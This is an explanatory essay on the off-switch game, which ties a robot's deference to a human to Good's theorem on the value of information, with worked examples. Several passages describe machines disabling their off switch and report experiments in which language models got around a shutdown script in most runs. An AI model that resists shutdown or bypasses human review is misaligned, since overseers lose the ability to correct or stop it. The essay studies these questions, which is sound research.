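# Value of information and agency structure in the off-switch game

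## The off-switch game and two explanations of its result

The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of a robot that is unsure what a human wants. The robot can take a particular action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human either approve it or switch the robot off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016, final version 2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proved that a robot whose only aim is the human's good does best to propose the action and wait, provided the human judges well. Researchers who study whether people could turn off an advanced AI system still argue over the result.

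There are two possible explanations for the result. It may follow from a general principle about decisions, that someone who can get information for free should take it. Or it may depend partly on the relation between the two players, since the human resembles an employer and the robot an employee.

### Why a machine might resist its off switch

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". But a machine with a goal can have a reason to prevent this, even without a survival instinct. A robot with the fixed goal of fetching coffee can't fetch it while switched off, so keeping people away from the switch serves its goal. As Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose the robot is certain the errand is worth 10 units and sees a one-in-five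 chance that somebody will press the switch. It expects 8 units if it leaves it alone and 10 if it disables the switch.

How much this argument proves about real machines is open to doubt. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that a machine may have many goals at once, including respect for human wishes, so staying on could serve one goal and frustrate the rest. He also reviews experiments on language models. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and announced partway through that the next request would trigger a shutdown script. Three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly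 how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared, so at least part of it looks like confusion about the task. The argument about fixed goals remains sound for a certain kind of idealised agent, the kind the off-switch game describes.

Nate Soares and colleagues had tried in 2015 to repair such an agent by adding terms to its goal, but the best they could get was a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept the agent rational and changed what it knows. Their robot has the right goal, which is to maximize the human's utility, but it is unsure what that utility is.

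### The rules

The game has two players, a robot R and a human H, and lasts one round. The robot has an action a in mind, whose utility to the human, U_a, may be positive or negative. Switching off has utility zero. This choice of baseline is arbitrary because only differences in utility affect the game.

The robot moves first. If it plays a, it acts without giving the human a chance to stop it. This is called bypassing, and disabling the switch is one way to do it. If the robot plays s, it switches itself off. If it plays w(a), it proposes the action and waits for the human to either approve it or switch the robot off. This last move, called deference, is the only one that gives the human a choice, and the robot cannot go ahead if the human refuses.

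| Robot's move | Human switches the robot off | Human approves |
|---|---|---|
| w(a): propose and wait | 0 | U_a |
| a: act at once | U_a | U_a |
| s: switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Each cell holds a single number because both players receive the same payoff. This is called a game of common payoffs, and it leaves no room for a conflict of interest. The robot's goal is a good outcome for the human, so it will leave the switch alone only if doing so improves that outcome. The game doesn't assume that the robot is obedient, since the table includes no reward for complying or penalty for bypassing the switch.

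In the standard statement of the game, given by Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, nature draws U_a from a probability distribution, and the human sees the draw but the robot does not. The robot has only a belief, which is a distribution over the values U_a might take. The motivation is that people cannot write down correctly what they want, so a robot is still uncertain after receiving its instructions. A robot could also know the human's tastes perfectly but lack a fact that the human knows, such as that the cheap hotel has flooded. In the one-round game, both kinds of ignorance amount to uncertainty about U_a.

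Let π(U_a) be the probability that the human approves an action of utility U_a. A human is rational in this game if they approve exactly those actions with U_a ≥ 0, so that π is 1 for these actions and 0 for all others. Other choices of π describe people who err, hesitate or press buttons at random.

The model is deliberately simple. "The Off-Switch Game" compares it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple model of many more complicated situations, and suggests that at the extreme H could be the human race and R all AI systems together. Wängberg and colleagues point out that the rules fit any case in which an agent may hand a decision to a person, with or without an off switch.

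### The deference incentive and Theorem 1

To find out whether the robot should defer, compare what it expects from deferring with what it expects from the better of its two other moves. The difference is the deference incentive, Δ:

Δ = E[π(U_a) · U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0}

Here E is the expected value according to the robot's belief. The first term is the value of proposing and waiting: the robot gets U_a when the human approves and nothing otherwise. The second is the value of deciding alone, by acting if the action looks good on average and switching off if it does not. When Δ is positive the robot strictly prefers to defer, and when Δ is negative it prefers to decide for itself. (Readers who turn to the 2016 text will find Δ described in words as the advantage of a over the next best option. The formula there compares w(a) with the others, and the restatement by Hadfield-Menell (2021), in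 *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, puts the words right.)

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) works through an example from a 2019 book by Russell. Rob, a software assistant, is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, her utility from the booking is equally likely to be any value between −40 and 60. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 10, compared with 0 for doing nothing. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice would like the hotel and approve, in which case the booking has an average utility of 30. There is a 40% chance that she refuses, which gives a utility of 0. Asking therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Δ = 18 − 10 = 8.

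Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper generalises the example. Suppose the human is rational. Then:

1. Δ ≥ 0. Deferring is never worse for the robot than acting at once or switching off.
2. If the robot gives some probability to U_a > 0 and some to U_a < 0, then Δ > 0, and deferring is the only best move.

The theorem also supplies the size of the incentive:

Δ = min{ E[U_a | U_a > 0] · Pr(U_a > 0), E[−U_a | U_a < 0] · Pr(U_a < 0) }

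In Rob's case, the first quantity is 30 × 0.6 = 18 and the second is 20 × 0.4 = 8. The smaller is the 8 units found above.

This result does not depend on the particular shape of the robot's beliefs. The robot can be nearly sure that the action is good and still do best to ask, though it gains less by asking. Neth moves Rob's range to between −10 and 90, which makes Rob 90% confident that Alice wants the hotel. Booking is now worth 40 and asking 40.5, so Δ has shrunk from 8 to 0.5. The theorem still holds because it assumes that asking costs nothing, but any cost above 0.5 would make booking the better choice.

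Later work has confirmed the result within its assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves, in a different formal setting, that a robot facing a fully rational human never disables its switch. It is less clear what the theorem establishes about actual software, because it concerns what an agent that maximises expected utility would have reason to do. Neth observes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to a rule such as "maximise expected utility".

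### Two readings of the result

On the information reading, the off-switch result is an application of the theorem that free information never lowers a single decision maker's expected utility. Alice's answer reveals to Rob whether the booking is good or bad for her. Rob asks for the same reason a driver checks the fuel gauge before a long stretch of empty road, and it is incidental that the information comes from a person who could switch him off. Neth presents the case for deference as a way of learning about someone's preferences, though he goes on to argue that deferring and learning can occur separately.

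The agency reading starts from the relation between the players. One wants something done and the other does it, like a principal and an agent in economics. In the usual example, an employer wants hard work, but the employee may prefer an easier day, and the employer cannot watch everything the employee does. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), which explains that year's economics prize for Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, attributes the difficulty to conflicting interests combined with actions that nobody can fully observe. A fixed salary would be enough if interests did not conflict, but when they do, the employer has reason to tie pay to results, even though results depend partly on luck. Since no contract can foresee every situation, the parties may also need to settle in advance who has the right to decide when they disagree.

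The off-switch game reminds people of this because the human wants something done but cannot spell out the instructions completely, and a deferring robot leaves the final decision to the human. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, proposes the economics of incomplete contracts as a framework for the whole problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. More recently, LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, uses the principal-agent framework to recast that problem as one of governance. The agency reading holds that the off-switch result depends on the relation between principal and agent, or derives from it, which is a stronger claim than that the vocabulary is useful.

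Rob has no interests of its own in the payoff table, which is awkward for that claim. An employee in the textbook model does have such interests, and the theory exists largely because of them. This difference does not settle the matter, because economists also study incomplete instructions and the right to decide, and both have some counterpart in the game. But it means that a likeness between the two cases is not enough to establish the claim.

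### The removal test

A better way to find out which assumptions of the game a result depends on is to remove or replace them one at a time and recompute Δ each time. The result depends on an assumption if Δ turns negative without it, but not if the robot still has reason to defer. The assumptions to test are the robot's uncertainty, the human's reliability, the binding force of the verdict, the human's superior knowledge and the common payoffs.

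The example of Rob and Alice illustrates the procedure. If a coin toss replaces Alice's judgement and everything else stays the same, π is one half whatever the hotel is worth to her. Asking her then leads to a booking half the time, for an expected utility of 5, while booking outright still yields 10. Δ falls from 8 to −5, so Rob should bypass Alice. The result therefore requires the human's decision to be connected in some way to the action's utility, and human control of the switch alone is not enough.

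The coin toss also exposes a weakness in the test, because both readings can explain the finding. A defender of the information reading will say that a coin carries no information about hotels, while a defender of the agency reading can answer that a principal who decides by coin toss is no longer acting as a principal. To separate the two readings, a replacement has to keep what one regards as essential and remove what the other does. Replacing the human with an accurate instrument would keep the information but remove the principal. Replacing the robot with one that has a private stake in acting would introduce the conflict of interest that economists study without changing what the human knows.

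The two explanations also lead to different expectations about how long deference lasts. If deference rests on information, it should weaken as the robot learns what the human wants, and it may vanish if the robot finds another way to learn the same thing. *The Off-Switch Game* raises that possibility: a robot with other sources might disable its switch, consult them and only then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats the lack of such sources as a further condition on the result, alongside a robot with well-calibrated uncertainty and a human whose interventions are good evidence. An employee who knows the job better than the boss, by contrast, may still follow instructions because the contract gives the boss the decision and penalizes disobedience. If the robot's deference were of that sort, it could continue after the robot had learned what the human wants, and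 designers would look to contract theory for ways to secure it. If it is not, they need to know how much the robot still has to learn from the human and how reliable the human's answers are.

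## The theorem on the value of information, its proof and its conditions

The information reading rests on a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, about fifty years before the off-switch game. His three-page note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence", proves that a rational decision maker who can make a free observation before choosing never expects to do worse by making it. If the robot's deference is an instance of this theorem, it depends on the theorem's conditions, some of which are hard to meet.

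### The problem Good was solving

Good was answering a difficulty that the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised in 1957 for the view that probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, retells Ayer's example of a racehorse named Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride, and another given that fact and many others about the race. On the logical view, both probabilities are correct. Anyone about to place a bet would rather use the second, but the logical view gives no reason to prefer it. Good's reason was that a bettor who uses more evidence can expect to win at least as much, and sometimes more.

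This doesn't quite answer Ayer's question, which was about evidence a person already has, whereas Good's theorem is about gathering more. Good replied that consulting one's own records is itself an observation. When it takes almost no effort, the theorem implies that one should do it, as with any other observation.

Several people had reached the idea before Good. Frank Ramsey sketched a proof in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that the philosopher Brian Skyrms found in Cambridge in 1986. In 1931 Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw, published an argument showing that, over repeated bets, a better-informed bettor's total expected gains are at least as large as a worse-informed bettor's. L. J. Savage proved a version in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and Good acknowledged that parts of the idea had appeared in two statistics textbooks of the 1960s.

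Two other works are closely related to the theorem. In 1951 David Blackwell worked out when one signal is more useful than another, not just more useful than no signal. Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" (1966) expressed the gain from information as the most a decision maker should pay to remove an uncertainty.

### The proof

Suppose someone must choose one act f from a finite list, and can first observe a signal y. Write E[U_f] for the expected utility of f according to their present beliefs, and E[U_f | y] for its expected utility given the signal y. The two ways of proceeding have these values:

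Choosing without the signal: max_f E[U_f]

Choosing after the signal: Σ_y Pr(y) · max_f E[U_f | y]

The theorem is that the second is never smaller than the first. The difference between them is the value of information.

For the proof, let f* be the best act without the signal. Whatever signal arrives, f* is still on the list, so the best act after y is worth at least as much as f* is after y:

max_f E[U_f | y] ≥ E[U_f* | y]

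Multiplying both sides by Pr(y) and summing over all signals turns the left side into the value of choosing after the signal. The right side becomes E[U_f*], because an act's expected utility after the signal, averaged over all signals, equals its expected utility now. E[U_f*] is the value of choosing without the signal, so the proof is complete.

Informally, an informed chooser can fit the act to the signal, while an uninformed one has to pick a single act for all signals. The informed chooser can also ignore the signal and pick f*, so the extra freedom can't lower their expected utility.

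The gain is zero if f* remains among the best acts after every signal that might arrive, and positive otherwise. Information therefore has value only if it might change the decision. The theorem's guarantee holds only on average, judged by the beliefs the person holds before the signal arrives. A truthful signal can still lead to a worse outcome on a particular occasion.

### A horse race

In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth illustrates the theorem with a race between two horses, A and B, which a bettor thinks equally likely to win. A bet on either horse wins $1 if that horse comes first and loses $2 if not. The bettor can also stay out, which pays $0. Each bet loses 50 cents on average, so without further information the best choice is to stay out.

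Now the bettor can listen to an accurate weather forecast. Rain and sunshine are equally likely. Horse A has a 3/4 chance of winning in the rain, and horse B has a 3/4 chance in the sun. If the forecast is rain, a bet on A is worth 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = 1/4. If the forecast is sun, a bet on B is worth the same. Listening first is therefore worth 25 cents. Perfect information (knowing the winner) would be worth a dollar, and no signal about this race could be worth more.

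If rain raised A's chance only to 60%, the forecast would still be informative about the race but worthless to the bettor. A bet on A would lose 20 cents on average even in rain, so the bettor would stay out in either weather.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, presents the theorem graphically, and the race can illustrate it. If q is the probability that A wins, a bet on A is worth 3q − 2, a bet on B is worth 1 − 3q, and staying out is worth 0. The value of the best option, plotted against q, falls until q is 1/3, stays flat until 2/3, and then rises. This curve is convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points never dips below it. The forecast splits a belief of 1/2 into beliefs of 3/4 and 1/4, which average to 1/2. The curve's height is 1/4 at both of those beliefs and 0 at 1/2. Every signal spreads beliefs around their starting point like this, and on a convex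 curve that cannot lower the average height.

Ramsey had argued from the same curve. He supposed that acts can vary continuously, like the size of a stake, so that any shift in probability changes which act is best. The curve then bends everywhere. In Skyrms's account of the manuscript, Ramsey concluded that learning whether a proposition k is true always has positive value unless k is irrelevant to the matter in hand. With only a few acts to choose from, as in the race, weak evidence can be relevant but have no value because it doesn't change which act is best.

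### Better and worse signals

Good's theorem compares a free signal with no signal. Blackwell's ordering covers the choice between two signals, such as a more reliable forecast and a less reliable one.

Describe a signal by the probability σ(y | ω) of receiving the message y when the true state of the world is ω. A second signal σ′ is a garbling of the first if someone could produce it by taking messages from the first and adding noise:

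σ′(y′ | ω) = Σ_y g(y′ | y) · σ(y | ω)

Here g(y′ | y) is the probability that the noise turns message y into message y′. It must not depend on ω, since noise that varied with the true state would itself carry information about that state. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye gives the example of a teacher who writes an exam date on paper and hands it to Ben, who has poor eyesight and copies out what he thinks it says. Ben's copy can't be a better guide to the date than the original.

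Blackwell proved that one signal is at least as useful as another to every expected-utility maximiser, whatever their beliefs, options and utilities, exactly when the second is a garbling of the first, meaning a copy with noise added. One half of the proof is easy, because a person with the better signal can add the noise themselves and so imitate anything that the holder of the worse signal could do. Ye illustrates this with two forecasts, one 90% reliable and the other 80%. Someone who follows the better forecast carries an umbrella on 90% of wet days and 10% of dry ones, which nobody could achieve with the worse forecast. If they instead follow the better forecast with probability 7/8 and do the opposite otherwise, they carry an umbrella on 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones, the same as someone who follows the worse forecast.

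In the horse race, A's chance of winning after a forecast of rain falls from 75% to 70% with the 90% forecast, and the value of listening falls from 25 cents to 10. With the 80% forecast, A's chance is 65%, which is too low to justify the bet, so the forecast has no value. Good's theorem is the extreme case of this ordering, because a constant message is a garbling of every signal.

The ordering leaves many pairs of signals unranked. For example, one forecaster might never miss rain but often predict it on dry days, while another never predicts rain on a dry day but often misses it. Neither forecast is a garbling of the other, and which is more useful depends on whether it is worse to get wet or to carry an umbrella unnecessarily.

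### What the proof takes for granted

The proof is short because its framework does much of the work. It relies on these premises:

1. The decision maker maximises expected utility.
2. The information is free. Neither getting it nor what it turns out to be changes how good any outcome is.
3. Every act available before the signal is still available after it.
4. The decision maker is certain that they will update by conditionalisation and then choose the best act by their new beliefs. To conditionalise is to adopt, as one's new probability for anything, one's old probability for it given what one has learned.
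5. The possible pieces of evidence form a partition: exactly one of them arrives, and they do not overlap.
6. The relevant facts about the world depend neither on which act the person chooses nor on whether they look.

The proof uses the third premise in its first step, which requires f* to still be available after the signal arrives. A robot that defers gives up this guarantee, since it can't go ahead after a refusal. Skyrms illustrates how observation can change a person's options with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello must keep a match dry. Asked one last time whether it is dry, he answers that he lit it a little while ago to make sure. The second premise can fail in a similar way when the robot observes a person. Neth points out that Rob's question about the expensive hotel might change what Alice wants.

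Ye uses a clock without numerals to show how the fifth premise can fail. Its single hand points in one of four directions, numbered 1 to 4, and a person looking from a distance can tell its position only to within one place on either side. A bet on "even" or on "odd" wins 40 cents if right and loses 60 if wrong. Before looking, the person thinks both equally likely and declines both bets. Suppose the hand is at 1. A look then narrows it down to 4, 1 or 2, two of which are even, so the person bets on even and loses. The same happens at every position, so looking guarantees a loss of 60 cents. This happens because the possible pieces of evidence overlap and the person can't tell which one they have. If they could, they would know that the hand was at the middle of the three positions.

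The sixth premise matters in Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to also take a second box, which visibly contains $1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news, so its followers take only the closed box. Suppose they could look inside it before choosing, and the predictor is equally reliable about people who look. Skyrms argues that they would refuse to look, because afterwards they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty.

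The theorem also concerns one person who both learns and chooses. As Neth notes, Good showed in 1974 that the argument does not apply to deciding whether somebody else should learn more before making a decision.

### Agents who give extra weight to bad outcomes

Decision theorists have debated the first premise longest. Many people avoid risk in ways that expected utility can't represent, and Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory tries to accommodate them. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow 2019) explains the calculation, which starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in turn. Expected utility theory weights an improvement by p, the probability of getting at least that much, while Buchak's theory weights it by r(p), where r describes the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a probability of one half gets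 a weight of only one quarter, so bad outcomes count for more than they do under expected utility.

Ye gives an example in which such an agent refuses free evidence. The example can be pictured as a draw from a bag containing one red ball, two white balls and three black balls. The agent uses r(p) = p² and must choose between two lotteries.

| | Red (1/6) | White (1/3) | Black (1/2) | Value before the draw | Value after hearing "not black" |
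|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10/36 | 40/36 |
| Lottery 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 5/36 | 44/36 |

Before the draw, Lottery 1 offers a 1/2 chance of getting at least 1 and a 1/6 chance of getting 1 more. Squaring these probabilities gives the lottery a value of (1/2)² + (1/6)² = 10/36. The value of Lottery 2 is −1 + (5/6)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 4 = 5/36, so the agent prefers Lottery 1.

Suppose someone offers to tell the agent, for free, whether the ball is black. If it is black, both lotteries pay nothing. If it is not, the chance of white rises from 1/3 to 2/3. Since the agent squares probabilities, the weight on the prize of 4 quadruples from 1/9 to 4/9, and Lottery 2 becomes the better choice. An agent who accepts the offer therefore gets the payoffs of Lottery 2 in every case. Before hearing the answer, the agent values those payoffs at 5/36, compared with 10/36 for choosing Lottery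 1 without the information, so it would pay up to 5/36 not to be told. An expected-utility maximiser would choose Lottery 2 with or without the information, so hearing it would make no difference.

Buchak's own explanation, in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), is that looking for evidence carries a risk of being misled, which the possible gains do not always offset. In the example, the agent is misled when the ball is red. The news that the ball isn't black is true, but it leads the agent to choose a lottery that loses 1 when the other would have gained 2. An expected-utility maximiser accepts such risks because the gains outweigh them on average.

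The problem extends beyond Buchak's formula. In 1988 Peter Wakker showed that it affects theories that give up the independence axiom, which says that a choice between two options should not depend on what happens in cases where they pay the same. People violate this axiom in practice. Offered a choice between $1,000 for certain and a lottery with an 89% chance of $1,000, a 10% chance of $2,000 and a 1% chance of nothing, many take the certain $1,000. When the shared 89% chance of $1,000 is removed from both options, many of the same people switch to the chance of $2,000. Campbell-Moore and Salow show that anyone with these preferences will want to avoid free information in one of the two choices.

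An agent can keep both its attitude to risk and the value of information if it is "resolute", meaning that it is certain to follow whichever plan looked best before the evidence came in. Ye proves that such an agent never prefers less evidence to more. In the ball example, a resolute agent could hear that the ball is not black and still take Lottery 1. But such an agent will sometimes act against its own current preferences, and decision theorists disagree about whether that is rational.

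### Agents without exact beliefs, and agents who doubt themselves

An agent may also lack exact probabilities. Some theories allow a rational person to hold a range of probabilities, such as 20% to 60%, when the evidence is too thin to justify a single figure. Free information can then make the range wider. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and offers the agent a bet that wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails. The bet has an expected value of 50 cents. A distant football match has also just ended, and the agent has no idea who won, so its probability for a home win ranges from 0 to 1. An informant offers to say whether the coin and the match "agree", which they do if the coin fell heads and the home side won, or if neither happened.

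If the answer is yes, the probability of heads equals that of a home win, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the answer is no, it equals the probability that the home side fails to win, which has the same range. An agent that judges each option by the least favourable probability in its range would have taken the bet before hearing the answer but will refuse it after either answer, so it would pay up to 50 cents not to hear.

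Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld concluded in 2008 that the only theory they knew of that never permits paying to avoid free data is the standard Bayesian one, with a single probability distribution that meets certain technical conditions. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, find this conflict puzzling because it seems irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, but it also seems rational to have imprecise beliefs. Other writers conclude that a theory must be flawed if it allows people to refuse free information.

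Neth objects that this test would count against expected utility too. The theorem needs more than an agent who does in fact update correctly. The agent must also be certain in advance of doing so, and few people have grounds for such confidence in themselves. In Neth's example a coin has an unknown bias, and Ann may watch one toss before betting on the next. After seeing heads she should think heads 2/3 likely next time, which makes a $1 bet at even odds worth 1/3 of a dollar. But she suspects that she might read too much into one toss and take a reckless bet that wins $2 or loses $10. By her present lights that bet is worth −$2. If ε is her probability of overreacting, watching the toss is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative once ε exceeds 1/7. She is then better off not watching, even if she would in fact have reacted perfectly well. (In Neth's version an overreaction leaves Ann 90%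 sure of heads, which makes the two bets equally attractive to her. Any higher figure makes the reckless bet the more tempting.)

Neth finds the same caution in ordinary life. Teachers mark essays without looking at the names, and investors avoid checking their portfolios every day, partly because they fear giving true information too much weight.

Ann doesn't trust her later opinions. Skyrms, building on work by Paul Graves, showed that the theorem holds without a definite proposition as evidence, or any particular account of how beliefs change, as long as the agent endorses its future beliefs in advance. This means that, on the supposition that it will later give a claim a probability of 70%, it gives that claim 70% now. But on the supposition that she will become 95% sure of heads, Ann still thinks heads is only 2/3 likely.

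### Robots that would decline to learn

In his paper on the off-switch game, Neth applies all three kinds of failure to robots. Designers might have good reason to build a robot that pays special attention to worst cases, or one that uses ranges of probability when data are scarce. A robot could also come to doubt its own updating without anyone intending it to. Conditionalisation is NP-hard, even to approximate, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general. An advanced system would also know that it is a physical device that can malfunction. Any of these robots could face a situation in which it would rather not learn what Alice wants, and it would then have no incentive to defer to her in order to learn it.

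A referee for Neth's paper suggested that if robots sensitive to risk or ambiguity are dangerous, designers could build robots without those traits instead. Neth grants that this is reasonable, but answers that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity and might want machines acting for them to share that attitude. A robot that could not share it would be a worse assistant, which Neth considers a significant drawback.

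The reply works better against the first two kinds of robot than against the third. Designers might choose a robot's attitude to risk, and Ye's resolute agents suggest that they could do so without making information unwelcome to it, but they cannot make exact updating computationally easy. Neth is right that any doubt will lead to a refusal in some situation, but how much doubt it takes depends on what the robot stands to gain from asking. In the first hotel example, asking and then deciding freely is worth 18 to Rob, and booking at once is worth 10. Suppose Rob fears that it might take Alice's answer in exactly the wrong way, giving up the booking when she approves and making it when she refuses. Asking would still be the better choice unless Rob thought this more than about 31% likely. When Rob is already 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, the gain from asking is so small that a doubt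 of little more than 1% outweighs it. Neth argues that even if refusals are rare, one could be enough to matter if it lets through an irreversible action.

Neth notes that current language models do not obviously follow any such decision rule, which weakens his objections as much as it weakens the guarantee. A language model that asks for permission may not be acting on Good's theorem, and one that fails to ask may not be avoiding information because it is cautious about risk.

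## Deriving the robot's deference from the theorem

If a robot meets the conditions of Good's theorem, its incentive to defer follows in a few lines. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem, and Russell (2017) noted the comparison on a workshop slide, directly under the off-switch result. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, called it a "direct analog". Neth considers the analogy imperfect because the robot may receive misleading signals. When the human is rational, however, the two results are the same calculation and give the same number.

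### The verdict as a signal

Write U for U_a, the utility of the proposed action. A robot that decides alone expects max{E[U], 0}, the second term of Δ.

If it defers to a rational human, it ends up with U when she approves and 0 when she refuses, which is always the larger of the two. Deferring is therefore worth E[max{U, 0}], and

Δ = E[max{U, 0}] − max{E[U], 0}

The two terms differ only in when the choice takes place. In the first, someone who knows U picks the larger of U and 0. In the second, the robot has to pick before learning U, based on U's average.

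Now take away the off switch and put the robot in Good's setting. It can still act or switch itself off, but before choosing it receives a free signal showing whether U is negative. If U is negative, the robot switches itself off and gets 0. If not, it acts and gets E[U | U ≥ 0] on average. Choosing after the signal is worth

Pr(U ≥ 0) · E[U | U ≥ 0] + Pr(U < 0) · 0 = E[max{U, 0}]

This equals the value of deferring. Choosing without the signal is worth max{E[U], 0}, as before. Δ is therefore the value of the information in the signal, and by Good's theorem it cannot be negative, which is the first half of Theorem 1.

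Deferring still prevents the robot from going ahead after a refusal, but here that doesn't lower its expected payoff. A rational human refuses only when U is negative, and a robot that learned U was negative would switch itself off anyway.

The signal gives the robot only the sign of U, but that counts as perfect information for this choice. A robot that knew the exact value of U would make the same choice, acting if U is positive and switching itself off if U is negative. This depends on there being a single action to accept or reject. If Rob had a second hotel in mind, he could not tell from Alice's approval of the first whether she would have liked the second better.

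The same formula appears in public health, in a problem that doesn't involve deference. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* considers a policy that is worth adopting if it prevents more than 500 strokes. If Y is the number it would prevent, adopting it has a net benefit of Y − 500 and doing nothing has a net benefit of 0. With U = Y − 500, the value of learning everything about the policy before deciding is the Δ above.

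### When deferring is strictly better

As in Good's theorem, whether Δ is strictly positive depends on whether the signal might change the robot's choice. Suppose E[U] is positive, so that the robot would act without the signal. Only learning that U is negative could change its choice, so the signal has value if and only if the robot gives some probability to U < 0. It must already give some probability to U > 0, because E[U] is positive.

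If E[U] is negative instead, the robot would switch itself off, and only learning that U is positive could change that. If E[U] is zero, the two moves tie. Unless U is certain to be zero, it could then be positive or negative, so either move could turn out to be the worse one.

So the signal can change the choice exactly when both signs are possible, which is the condition in the second half of Theorem 1. In Russell's version of the condition, the robot strictly prefers to defer unless it is certain that it is about to do what the human would have done in its place.

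### The hotel example as a proof

Russell proves the result in an endnote by splitting an integral at zero. Let p(u) be the probability density that the robot gives to each value u. Then

Acting: ∫_{u<0} u · p(u) du + ∫_{u>0} u · p(u) du

Deferring: 0 + ∫_{u>0} u · p(u) du

The first integral can't be positive, because it adds up losses. Deferring replaces it with zero and leaves the second integral alone.

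In the hotel example, Rob spreads its belief evenly from −40 to 60, so p(u) is 1/100 throughout that range. Losses contribute −8 to the expected value of acting and gains contribute 18, for a total of 10. Deferring has an expected value of 18, which is 8 higher, because Alice would stop the bad bookings.

The endnote compares deferring only with acting, so it leaves the other half of the theorem, the comparison with switching off, to prove. Switching off avoids the losses but also forgoes the gains, so deferring is better by 18.

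Russell also mentions in passing a case in which the range runs from −60 to 40. The average is now −10, so Rob alone would drop the plan, and dropping it is worth 0. If Rob asks, Alice has a 40% chance of approving, with an average gain of 20, so asking is worth 40% × 20 = 8. Δ is again 8, but it now comes from keeping bookings that Alice would have enjoyed instead of preventing ones that she would have disliked. A robot that would otherwise have switched itself off therefore has just as much reason to put its proposal to her as one that would have gone ahead.

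Russell then adds a cost for interrupting Alice. In the original example, Rob should ask only if that cost is below 8 units, so Δ is a price in Howard's sense.

### A formula for normal beliefs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted Δ for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. An exact formula for this case comes from an older tool of business statistics, the unit normal loss integral, which Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer discussed in the 1960s. Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, give it in a form equivalent to

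E[max{U, 0}] = μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. To get Δ, subtract max{μ, 0}. When μ is positive, this means subtracting μ, and μ · Φ(μ/σ) − μ equals −μ · Φ(−μ/σ). When μ is negative, there is nothing to subtract. Both cases fit one expression:

Δ = σ · φ(μ/σ) − |μ| · Φ(−|μ|/σ)

With μ = 1 and σ = 1, this is 0.242 − 0.159, or about 0.083. Doubling σ to 2 gives 0.704 − 0.309, or about 0.40.

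| Δ for a normal belief | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| μ = 1 | 0.004 | 0.083 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| μ = 2 | under 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.17 | 0.79 |

The incentive grows along each row and shrinks down each column. As σ rises, Δ rises at the rate φ(μ/σ), which is always positive. As μ moves away from zero, Δ falls at the rate Φ(−|μ|/σ), which is the probability that the human would overrule what the robot would have done alone. If the robot already expects to be overruled only rarely, its incentive is small, and growing more optimistic reduces it only a little further.

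The exact shape of the belief has a fairly small effect on Δ. Replacing Rob's even spread from −40 to 60 with a normal belief that has the same mean and standard deviation lowers Δ from 8 to about 7.2.

Lee and colleagues apply the mathematics to a trial of inhalers in 449 patients with chronic lung disease. Valuing a year of full health at 50,000 Canadian dollars, they estimate that treatment with three drugs is worse than treatment with one by $2,668 per patient, with a standard deviation of $4,645. With those two figures, the formula for Δ implies that finding out for certain which of the two treatments is better would be worth about $820 per patient. (Lee and colleagues arrive at $1,019 because they include a third treatment.) A robot with the same belief about U would also gain about $820 by deferring to a rational human, even though the choice between inhalers involves no employer,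 employee or off switch.

### Why a wider spread never lowers Δ

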